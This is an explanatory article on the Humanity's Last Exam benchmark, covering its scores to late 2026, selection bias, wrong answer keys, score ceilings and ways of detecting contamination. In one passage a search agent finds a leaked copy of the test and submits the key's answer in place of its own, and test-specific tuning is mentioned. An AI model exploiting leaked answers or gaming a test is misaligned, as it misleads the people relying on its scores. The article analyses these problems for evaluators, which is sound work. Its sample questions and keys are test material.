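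Calibration error has fallen since the first results, partly because rising accuracy lowers it even when a model's stated confidence stays the same. A model that gives 91% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 83% if its accuracy is 8%, and 45% if its accuracy is 46%. On Scale Labs' ranking of November 2026, two models had almost the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The model with the 51% error is about as overconfident as o1 was at launch. The other must have learned to state lower confidence on questions it was likely to get wrong, which makes it much more useful to someone who can't check the answers.

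### Why the first scores were low by construction

GPT-4o scored 2.7% in the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had screened every question for difficulty against these four models, and they acknowledge that the low scores are partly a result of that screening.

If models always gave the same answer to the same question, all four would have scored near zero, except on the multiple-choice questions that one model was allowed to get right. They scored higher because their answers vary. Suppose a pool holds 100 questions, 50 that a model never gets right and 50 that it gets right half the time. The model would score 25% on the whole pool. The selection removes the 25 or so questions that it happens to answer correctly, which leaves 75. When the model takes the test again, it gets about half of the remaining 25 answerable questions right and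 scores about 17%. The selection would also remove any questions that the model always gets right, so they would add nothing to its score. HLE's scores are much lower than in this example because several models had to fail each question and contributors could revise a question until the models failed it.

The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the questions were also hard for models of that period that had not screened them. Grok 2 scored only 3.0%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after HLE, scored 7.8%, slightly less than o1. But on the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, and some of that gap may exist only because o1 helped to screen the questions and o3-mini did not.

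A comparison with people is harder to justify. In the abstract of the *Nature* version, the organisers write that the results highlight "a marked gap" between models and human experts, but they give no human score, and the questions were chosen because models failed them. If the organisers had instead rejected every question that four particular professors could answer, those professors would have scored close to zero, however good they were as scholars. Each question's author can answer it, but a zoologist who knows the tendons of a hummingbird's tail will probably fail the question about random processes and most of the rest of the exam, so the comparison is really with about a thousand people, each answering the questions they wrote.

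A fair comparison between models and experts would need questions chosen without regard to whether either group could answer them, and experts who had not seen the questions before. HLE is better suited to comparing newer models with each other, since none of them was used to select the questions.

### Scores from the launch to November 2026

All scores in this table come from runs without search or other tools. Text-only scores leave out questions with images, so they cover about 86% of the set.

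| Date | Model | Full set | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Launch | o1 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| Launch | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 8.5% |
| Launch | o3-mini (high effort) | – | 13.4% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| March 2026 | Top of Scale Labs' text-only ranking | – | 37.7% |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (very high effort) | 46.1% | – |
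| November 2026 | Top of Scale Labs' full-set ranking | 54.8% | – |

The March figure is from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is listed on Codesota, a site that collects published results.

The top-scoring model in November 2026 led the next by more than 8 points, far more than the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. Scale Labs ranks a model by counting how many others have confidence intervals entirely above its own, so the next five models, which scored from 44.3% to 46.5%, tied for second place.

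Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 2,158 text-only questions. In August 2026 its highest score was 55.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as a fallback. That is slightly higher than the top score in the table, but the questions and the grader differ, so it doesn't show that Fable 5 is the better model.

Results with tools belong in a separate ranking. The video-call company Zoom set one up, the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, and complains that other sites mix full-set and text-only scores. Zoom also writes that models generally do worse on the full set, though at launch GPT-4o and o1 both did slightly better on it. Codesota's single column of scores can easily mislead readers. It lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 54, above Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.44, but only the Gemini score comes from Scale Labs' ranking.

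Scores also vary with the amount of reasoning. In the *Nature* version, the organisers grouped the replies of several reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled, up to about 16,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), then fell. The organisers conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. The data can't quite show that, because models tend to write most on the questions that are hardest for them, which they would often get wrong at any length. A better test would give the same model the same questions with different reasoning budgets.

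Phan and colleagues wrote in the preprint that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025, but did not specify whether the models would have tools. Models without tools improved more slowly. The best score in the *Nature* version, which the journal accepted in late November 2025, is GPT-5's 25.3%, and in March 2026 the top text-only score was still 12 points short of 50%. Models passed 50% later in 2026. The forecast was much too early, though a rise from 8% to almost 55% in under two years is very fast. The organisers left the forecast out of the *Nature* version, along with the claim that HLE was designed to be the last test of its kind.

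Developers are starting to leave HLE out of their announcements. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine benchmarks from the company's graphs. HLE is not among them, although one is the Artificial Analysis index, which in October still included HLE-Diamond, a selection of HLE questions. The Center for AI Safety maintains a revised edition, HLE-Rolling, for use once models approach the highest score possible on the original. The version of 17 September 2026 replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Scores on HLE-Rolling can't be added to the table above.

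### What a high score would show

The organisers write that high accuracy on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, and a command of current scientific knowledge. It would not by itself show, in their view, that a model can do research on its own or that it has artificial general intelligence. They describe HLE as a complement to tests of open-ended work, and the *Nature* version cites two that use tasks from people's jobs, the Remote Labor Index and GDPval.

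Even "expert-level" overstates the result in one respect, because HLE's rules exclude much of what experts do. The organisers told reviewers to give zero to questions that ask for a proof, an explanation of why something happens, or a new theory, because no program could mark the answers reliably. Mathematicians mainly produce proofs, but the mathematics questions, which make up 41% of HLE, require none. Reviewers also accepted only questions with known answers, so a model doesn't have to decide which problem is worth working on or notice that a problem has no solution. But the phrase also understates the result, because no single expert could answer half of these questions across a hundred subjects.

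Critics object to the idea of such an exam. In an article published by the University of Sydney (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who once led the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that a static test misses what matters about people, their ability to take on problems nobody had imagined. According to the article, developers cram by tuning models to do well on a particular test without making them better at anything else. HLE's public questions make this possible. Scores on the private questions would help detect it, but Scale Labs does not report them.

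Another objection, from researchers at Google, is that benchmarks such as HLE measure the hardest thing a model can do and hide how often it fails at easy things. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They arranged the prompts in groups of four close variants. The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a whole group.

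Most of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since a model that independently gets each of four prompts right 97% of the time gets all four right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters in practice because someone who relies on a model for many small steps needs nearly all of them to be right, and an HLE score comes from one attempt at each question. However, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues found were in visual perception, so their results are weaker evidence of unreliability in work that involves only text.

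### One factor behind the subject scores

Phan and colleagues also report scores by subject. Some of these scores rest on very few questions, so they are weak evidence that one model is better than another at a subject. On the text-only engineering questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.5% and o1 4.8%. The percentages fit a set of 62 questions, which would mean that R1 got nine right and o1 three.

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, asked whether the subjects measure different abilities at all. They gave the 513 text-only multiple-choice questions to 37 models and kept the 29 that returned a usable answer to at least 95% of them. They then dropped 85 questions that all 29 models got wrong, because such questions can't show any difference between them. That left 428. (Some had as few as two options and others as many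 as 21, although the *Nature* version promises at least five, so the 4.8% ceiling on blind guessing is only approximate.)

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. For a question with the median discrimination, 1.49, a model one unit stronger has an 82% chance and a model one unit weaker 18%.

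If chemistry and history were separate abilities, models that do well on one chemistry question should do especially well on other chemistry questions, beyond what their general strength predicts. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in four ways. With only 29 models, chance alone produces some apparent grouping, so they compared each result with simulated data in which a single ability determined every answer.

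| Test | HLE | Average with one ability | Sign of separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answer patterns that subject labels explain | 3.5% | 3.1% | above 4.2% |
| Extra similarity of questions within a subject (effect size) | 0.016 | 0.006 | above 0.047 |
| Lowest correlation between subject ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | a low value |
| Median correlation between models' rankings in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | a low value |

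On the first three tests, HLE looks like a test of one ability. The first is the most informative because in simulations it usually detected separate abilities, even fairly closely related ones (a correlation of 0.8). The third would usually have missed abilities that similar. But the rankings of models differed between subjects more than a single ability can explain, since fewer than 1% of the single-ability simulations gave a correlation as low as 0.43.

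Sharma and colleagues conclude that one general factor dominates and that small differences between subjects may exist. This seems right for the questions they studied, and it agrees with the single factor that Shi and colleagues found across 54 benchmarks. They call the factor "general reasoning", which goes further than their evidence. The analysis shows that the same models tend to do well everywhere, but broad knowledge would also produce that pattern.

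The result also covers little of mathematics, HLE's largest subject. Mathematics makes up 78 of the 428 questions, or 18%, compared with 41% of the full exam, because most of the mathematics questions aren't multiple-choice. On all the text-only questions at launch, o3-mini scored 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities, while o1 scored 7.4% and 8.8%. Gaps of that size, with each model ahead in one subject, look like a real difference between the two models, and the study can't rule that out.

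Sharma and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's unusually low estimated ability to an unstable estimate, but the way HLE was made probably explains it. GPT-4o was the only one of the 29 models that had been used to screen the questions, so the exam contains few multiple-choice questions that it got right during screening.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated where on the ability scale the questions measure most precisely. A question best separates models that have about an even chance of getting it right. Across all the questions, precision peaks slightly below the middle of the scale, where most of their models sit, and falls steeply above it, where there were only two or three, led by Claude Opus 4.7. They infer that HLE may not separate the strongest models well. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because it shifted when they repeated the estimation from different starting values. It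 also depends heavily on questions whose estimated discrimination was so extreme that they capped it at 5. Since a question's weight grows with the square of its discrimination, each of these counts for about eleven times as much as a typical one.

This calculation also leaves out the 85 questions that every model failed. As models improve, those questions are the most likely to show differences between them, provided their listed answers are correct.

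## Wrong answers in the key of Humanity's Last Exam

A model can be marked wrong on an HLE question because its answer is wrong or because the answer key is wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI agents for scientific research, argued that errors in the key were common for chemistry and biology questions. Andrew White announced the results under the title *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*.

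### The audit of chemistry and biology questions

FutureHouse gave each text-only chemistry and biology question, with its listed answer and explanation, to a literature-search agent, a language model that searched scientific papers for evidence for or against the answer. Because such an agent makes mistakes, human experts then checked a sample of 150 questions. They judged that published research contradicted the listed answer on about 29% of them and supported it on about 51%. The other 19% depended on unstated assumptions or on opinion. The 29% figure has a sampling margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

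One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The keyed answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made it only a few atoms at a time, and it decays within about a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid and to react with other elements, which would make it neither a gas nor noble. The models failed the question, as its contributor needed, but a chemist could reasonably reject the answer.

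HLE's organisers partly accepted the criticism. In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of questions in full, then discussed each suspected error with the students and the question's author until they agreed. They found disagreement on about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, each checked by several reviewers. When they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss an old paper that confirms the answer, and that some answers come from unpublished laboratory experience.

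Both arguments have some force. A literature search can't refute an unpublished observation. But contributors were supposed to write questions whose answers other experts in the field would accept, and Scale Labs still describes the questions as precise and unambiguous. An answer supported only by the question author's experience doesn't fit that description well. The organisers' procedure may also favour the key, because the question's author takes part in the discussion and has a reason to defend the answer. Even the organisers' figure of 15.4% is more than twice the 6.5% of faulty questions that Gema and colleagues estimated for MMLU.

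### How the filter concentrates errors

HLE's filter, like MMLU-Pro's, favours questions with wrong keys, because a model fails them even when it gives the right answer.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the sound ones. All 50 questions with wrong keys get through. Of the 950 sound questions, only the 190 that the models fail get through. The share with wrong keys is now

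0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19) ≈ 21%.

The contributors were right 95% of the time, but a fifth of the resulting exam is wrong. More generally, if a share e of submissions have wrong keys and the models solve a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong keys after the filter is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)).

With e still at 5%, the share of remaining questions with a wrong answer in the key is 9.5% when the models solve half of the sound questions and 34% when they solve nine-tenths. Filtering with a stronger model therefore removes more questions but leaves a higher proportion of wrong answers in the key.

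The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key. But a contributor may make a common mistake that the models also make, and the filter then rejects the question. The calculation also assumes that wrong keys are as common among easy submissions as among hard ones. They are probably more common among hard ones, which would make s matter less because the models would have failed many of those questions anyway.

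The last assumption is that human review doesn't change the share of wrong answers. If reviewers caught half of the questions with wrong answers and rejected no sound ones, the share would fall from 21% to about 12%. HLE's reviewers rejected most of the questions they saw, but they didn't have to check long solutions. If they rejected sound and faulty questions at the same rate, the share would stay at 21%.

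HLE's figures give a rough estimate of how much its filter, which removed questions that models could answer, raised the share of wrong keys. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed the filter. If every question with a wrong key passed, the share of wrong keys rose by a factor of about 5.4, and an error rate of 3% among submissions would become 16%. The true factor is probably lower, because contributors often revised and resubmitted questions, and the 70,000 attempts count each version separately.

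If this account is right, many questions with wrong keys should also turn out to be fairly easy once someone corrects the keys, since the models failed them only because the keys were wrong.

### HLE-Verified and its two stages

The largest check so far, *HLE-Verified* (2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues judged each question, its final answer and its explanation separately. They work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops its Qwen models, and they tested Qwen models among others.

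In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each part was valid. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and a model compared their answers with the key. If strong models all failed a question, experts might look at it again, but agreement among models did not count as proof that an answer was right. Reviewers at Alibaba then confirmed a question only if they found both the question and the answer sound. They confirmed 668, or 27%.

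In the second stage, two separate teams of experts proposed repairs to the remaining questions that looked fixable. They could correct a question but not change what it was meant to test. Language models also suggested repairs, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues labelled the last 689 uncertain and noted what kind of specialist could settle each one.

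Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these numbers don't mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. The published results can be used to estimate how many questions had an edit to the question or answer, which can affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on text-only questions with such edits and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its score on the unedited questions stayed the same, the edited ones make up about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Among the questions the experts could settle, the share with wrong keys must be lower than that, because some of the edits only fixed notation. In computer science, faulty notation or terminology accounted for 95% of the faults in the wording of questions.

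The uncertain label often reflects the limits of the reviewers' expertise rather than a flaw in the question. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer more objectively. They labelled most unconfirmed questions in engineering and the humanities as uncertain, and some of these may be good questions.

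In mathematics and biology, the experts usually reached a verdict. Of the questions they had not confirmed in the first stage, they judged the listed answer wrong for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. If biology had the same proportion of confirmed questions as HLE overall, about 28% of all biology answers would be wrong. FutureHouse's experts found almost the same error rate for chemistry and biology using a different method.

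Some of the errors are obvious. One medical question describes complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of nerve cells running through the brainstem, instead of in the midbrain, where the nerve begins. For a mathematics question, the key gave a general formula that fails in cases small enough to count directly.

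Another correction, to a question about speculative decoding, is easier to dispute. This technique speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asks what share of proposals the main model should be expected to accept when the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because computer chips carry out the two models' calculations differently and get slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who had run the test might prefer the original answer. HLE's organisers say reviewers overlook this kind of practical knowledge, although a question with two defensible answers is still a poor one.

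### What the corrections did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on the original and revised text-only questions and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45% | 36% |
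| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73% | 63% |

Without the wrong answers in the key, every model scored between 8 and 12 points higher, and the ranking stayed the same apart from the tie between Opus 4.5 and Qwen.

Calibration error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose. This would happen if the models' stated confidence had not changed, so the fall isn't separate evidence that the corrections are good. But on questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair. Zhai and colleagues suggest using low confidence to find faulty questions. A difference that small could help reviewers decide where to look first, but it would miss many faults.

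The results fit the prediction about corrected questions well. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast both scored higher on the corrected questions than on the ones that needed no correction. GPT-5.2's score on the corrected questions rose from 14% before the corrections to 52% after them, while its score on the unedited questions works out at about 40%. Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose from 8% to 43%, compared with about 24% on the unedited questions.

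However, the repair process could have produced some of the same pattern. The model that proposed repairs received earlier models' answers, so an answer that models tend to give was more likely to become the new key. Experts made the final decision, but if they favoured the models' answer in doubtful cases, the revised key would overstate the models' accuracy. Experts who haven't seen any model's answer could test this by solving a sample of the revised questions from scratch.

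### Sixteen faulty answers in physics

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), a team led from Durham University, found more wrong answers while preparing a different experiment. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines whether language models can find mistakes in other models' reasoning, so the team needed physics problems with reliable answers. They took HLE's text-only physics questions and removed those that were multiple-choice or tested recall instead of multi-step reasoning. Among the 99 that remained, they found 16 whose listed answer was incorrect or physically impossible, and they reported these to HLE's organisers.

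The rate of wrong answers is 16%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, which is close to the organisers' 15.4% for the whole set. The 99 questions were not a random sample, so the rate may be different for physics questions that test recall or are multiple-choice.

Yeadon and colleagues also discarded questions that had no single right answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. Solving it requires assuming a maximum number of cycles. The key uses 10 million, but engineers also commonly use 1 million, and a model that does so is marked wrong. Three other questions are set in imaginary universes whose rules are too vague to determine an answer.

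The main experiment suggests that a model grader is unlikely to expose wrong answers in the key. Yeadon and colleagues took sound solutions and told seven models that a wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of sound solutions in which the models reported an error rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the model identified a specific, correct step in the middle of the reasoning as the error. HLE's grader is even less likely to detect a wrong key because it only compares final answers.

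### The highest score a perfect model could get

If a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 1 − e. In November 2026, the top score on Scale Labs' ranking was 54.8%. The table shows what that score would mean at several error rates if the model never matches a wrong answer in the key.

| Wrong keys | Highest score for a perfect model | Sound questions that the top model gets right | Its failures that are due to the key |
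|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 58% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 61% | 22% |
| 15% | 85% | 64% | 33% |
| 20% | 80% | 69% | 44% |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 66% |

An error rate near 15% seems the most reasonable estimate for the whole set, given the organisers' figure and the physics result, though the corrections in HLE-Verified suggest that it could be 20% or more. The evidence supports a rate of 30% only in biology and chemistry, and perhaps mathematics. The ceiling on scores is therefore probably between 75% and 85%.

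HLE is not saturated by this measure. The top model still has at least 20 points to gain, and it clearly leads the second-best model, so the test still separates the two. But the best score has risen by about 30 points since GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the summer of 2025, or around 2 points a month. At that pace, a model would reach 75% in the autumn of 2027 and 85% in early 2028. These dates are rough, because progress usually slows near the top of a test.

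Errors in the answer key already matter for anyone who studies the questions that models get wrong. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a third of the top model's failures would be correct answers that the grader marked as wrong. The proportion must be higher among questions that every model fails, such as the 85 that Sharma and colleagues set aside. A researcher who wants to find out what the best models can't do would naturally pick these questions, and they are the ones most in need of checking.

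Replacing easy questions with harder ones makes the problem worse unless experts check the new answers carefully. This applies to HLE-Rolling because its replacement questions come from the private set, which went through the same kind of filter.

### Scores above the ceiling

A model might one day score higher than a perfect model should. If 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly should score 85%. To score 90%, a model would have to match at least a third of the wrong answers, even if it got every other question right. An obvious explanation would be contamination, meaning that the model saw the answers in training or found them through web search.

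There are other possible explanations. The estimate of the ceiling could be too low, since experts sometimes dispute an answer that is correct. A model could also make the same mistake as the contributor, perhaps because both relied on the same textbook. Or it could guess which answer the contributor wanted. For example, a model that recognises the question about the rarest noble gas as a trick might answer oganesson without having seen the key.

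Researchers could test for memorisation before a model passes the ceiling. They could choose questions where the key's answer is demonstrably wrong and too odd to reach by reasoning, then count how often a model gives that answer. In HLE-Verified, the models of early 2026 matched the original key on only 8% to 20% of the edited questions, and some of those matches were correct answers, so the models can't have memorised more than a small part of that key.

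### HLE-Diamond

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis adopted HLE-Diamond, a dataset that carries the name of the Center for AI Safety, for its main index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* calls it a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 HLE questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 include an image, about twice the share in the full exam.

That description omits how the questions were chosen, who corrected them, and how many wrong answers remain in the key. It is unclear whether HLE-Diamond uses the corrections in HLE-Verified. The word "refined" suggests that the Center removed or repaired faulty questions, but without an error rate nobody can calculate a score ceiling for the new set.

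Artificial Analysis runs each question once, without tools, and uses a model grader. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in the first results, at 68%, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gap is far too large to be chance.

IT之家 links the wide gaps in the new index to the index's greater use of private questions. Private questions can't explain the gap on HLE-Diamond, because Artificial Analysis lists that test's questions as public. Kimi may be weaker on this material.

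If Opus 5.5 had not learned or guessed any of the key's wrong answers, its 68% score would mean that at most 32% of the key is wrong. But it isn't possible to tell how much of the score comes from a more accurate key and how much from the choice of questions. Testing the same model on the old and new versions of these 1,000 questions and answers would show the effect of the corrections.

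## Test questions that leak into training data and web searches

Contamination can happen in training or through a web search during the test. A search leaves a record, and the tester can control which sites the model visits. Leaks in training are harder to trace because most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer the leak from how the model behaves.

### Looking for test questions in training data

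In the most common check, the developer splits each test question into overlapping runs of, say, ten words, and a program flags any training text that contains one of them. The 11-word question "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?" contains two such runs. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

The check sometimes raises false alarms. Two algebra questions in MMLU are about different theorems but have the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True", so the program can mistake one for the other. The check also misses reworded questions. For example, "What is the planet with the shortest orbit?" asks for the same fact as the original but shares no ten-word sequence with it.

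A model can score much higher after training on test questions that the overlap check misses. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a strong language model reword MMLU's questions until the overlap check no longer matched them to the originals. They trained Meta's Llama 2 on the reworded questions 16 times over. The 13-billion-parameter version's MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, almost level with GPT-4's 86.4%. Training it instead on Chinese translations of the questions and options raised the score to 80.9%. In trials on three MMLU subjects, a check for matching ten-word sequences found none of the reworded or translated questions.

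Sixteen passes over the whole test is far more exposure than a model would get by accident. Yang and colleagues also checked real training sets and found that one part of FLAN, a collection of training exercises, contained reworded versions of 76 MMLU questions. That is 0.5% of the test, so it could add at most half a point to a score. Meta had earlier found, in analyzing Llama 2, that more than 10% of MMLU's test questions were highly contaminated.

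Yang and colleagues found the FLAN questions in two steps. A program that compares meanings first picked the training text most similar to each test question, and GPT-4 then judged whether the two were the same question. The method worked well in the trials, but it still requires access to the training data.

It also isn't always clear what should count as a leak. One MMLU question is about what type of meat is in a Reuben sandwich, and an exercise in FLAN includes the same question after a description of the sandwich. But a model could learn the answer just as well from an encyclopedia, and MMLU was meant to measure what models learn from reading.

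A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. This takes little effort, but it fails when someone copies the questions without the string. Researchers at Scale AI found copies of HLE and of the science test GPQA from which third parties had removed the string. The string also doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on the test.

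Outsiders can check for leaked test questions without seeing a model's training data. They show the model a question with three of its four answer options and ask for the fourth. If the model repeatedly gives the exact wording of options that nobody could guess, it has probably seen the test. In a stricter version, the model gets only the question. Some models from 2024 responded to MMLU questions with all the original options, word for word.

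This method can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the three visible options are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", any competent model can supply the fourth without having seen the question. A model trained on reworded questions can give the answers but not the original wording, so the method will miss the contamination. It might well have missed it in the Llama 2 model that reached 85.9%.

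Testers can also compare a model's scores on old and new questions. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed on known dates and groups them by whether they date from before or after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A model that has memorised older material should score lower on the later questions. But it may also score lower because it doesn't know the newer facts, so each prompt includes a passage and an instruction to answer from it.

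For tests of reasoning, researchers can write new questions that closely match the old ones. Researchers wrote GSM1K to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and many models scored clearly lower on the new set. The comparison depends on how well the two sets match, because a slightly harder new set would also lower the scores.

### MMLU-CF and its private half

In *MMLU-CF*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft Research tried to replace MMLU with a test that models could not have memorised. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, removed badly formatted ones, picked 50,000 of suitable difficulty and had three language models rate them for quality. They selected 20,000 of these, published half and kept the other half private.

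They also reworded each question, shuffled its options, and in about half the cases replaced one option with "None of the other choices". If the replaced option was the correct answer, "None of the other choices" becomes correct, so a model that has memorised the original answer will not find it in the list.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF (private half) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 |
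| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | 13.1 |
| Gemma2-27B | 75.2% | 63.9% | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.4% | 58.2% | 13.2 |

These models are now old, but their results show how hard it is for any such comparison to separate memorisation from difficulty. Zhao and colleagues present GPT-4o's drop as a sign that the new test is both harder and free of contamination. But they deliberately chose harder questions, because GPT-4o had rated nearly a third of MMLU's as easy. The option "None of the other choices" also makes a question harder, even for a model that has never seen it. The 14.6-point drop therefore can't be used to estimate how much GPT-4o had memorised.

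Differences between models' score drops are more informative. Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-70B had almost the same score on MMLU, but Llama was 5 points ahead on MMLU-CF. Qwen may have seen more of MMLU in training, or it may just be weaker on harder questions.

The private half is most useful as a check on the published half. When Zhao and colleagues released their results, models' scores on the two halves typically differed by less than a point, within the margin of error of about 1.3 points. If a later model does much better on the published half, it has probably trained on those questions.

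Even the private half may be contaminated, because the questions came from public websites and the originals may be in a model's training data. Yang and colleagues showed that training on reworded questions raises scores on the originals, and training on the originals probably also raises scores on reworded versions.

### Signs of memorisation in newer models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for MMLU's questions, measured how far newer models' accuracy fell when the wording changed, and tested whether the models could reconstruct the questions from memory. The web search found that 13.8% of the questions were contaminated overall and 66.7% in the worst subject. In the memory test, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation across six leading models.

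Neither figure shows what share of a model's correct answers come from memory. MMLU's makers collected its questions from the internet, so many of them should be expected to appear there, and a question on the web is not necessarily in a model's training data. A model may also have memorised a question that it would have answered correctly anyway.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* uses three methods to detect contamination, and all three rank the four subject groups in the same order, with STEM the most contaminated and the humanities the least. This agreement is the paper's best evidence, since three random orders would match only about once in 576 times. Leaks are the obvious explanation, but STEM questions might also have a more standard form, making them easier to reconstruct and more sensitive to rewording.

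Contamination may be one reason tests saturate so quickly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests this about tests such as MMLU-Pro, on which Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1%. The article also suggests that researchers may tune their models to particular tests, even unintentionally. Checks on training data would not find this tuning, because it raises scores without any leak of questions.

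### Agents that find the answers online

HLE's organisers removed easily searchable questions, but they could not stop people from uploading copies of the test afterwards. Users have to request access to the official copy on Hugging Face, but anyone with access can repost the questions and answers publicly.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for such copies in the sources that search agents used. The researchers, all at Scale AI, ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on HLE in May and June 2025, a few months after its release. They recorded the address of every page an agent retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any address retrieved for it contained both "huggingface" and "hle".

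| Agent | Usable HLE questions | Contaminated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 2,500 | 84 | 3.4% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 2,497 | 86 | 3.4% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 2,379 | 80 | 3.4% |

In one case, Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of HLE, and gave that one instead. On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher.

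Han and colleagues reran the contaminated questions with all of Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. The same agents answered the same questions both times, so the questions being easier can't explain the fall. Across all of HLE, the fall amounts to about half a point (3.4% of 15), which matters only when two agents' scores are very close.

About 1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions were contaminated, and two of the agents got all of those right. On GPQA, the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on the rest. Their scores hardly changed when they had no search, so they could apparently answer most of the questions they got right without looking anything up.

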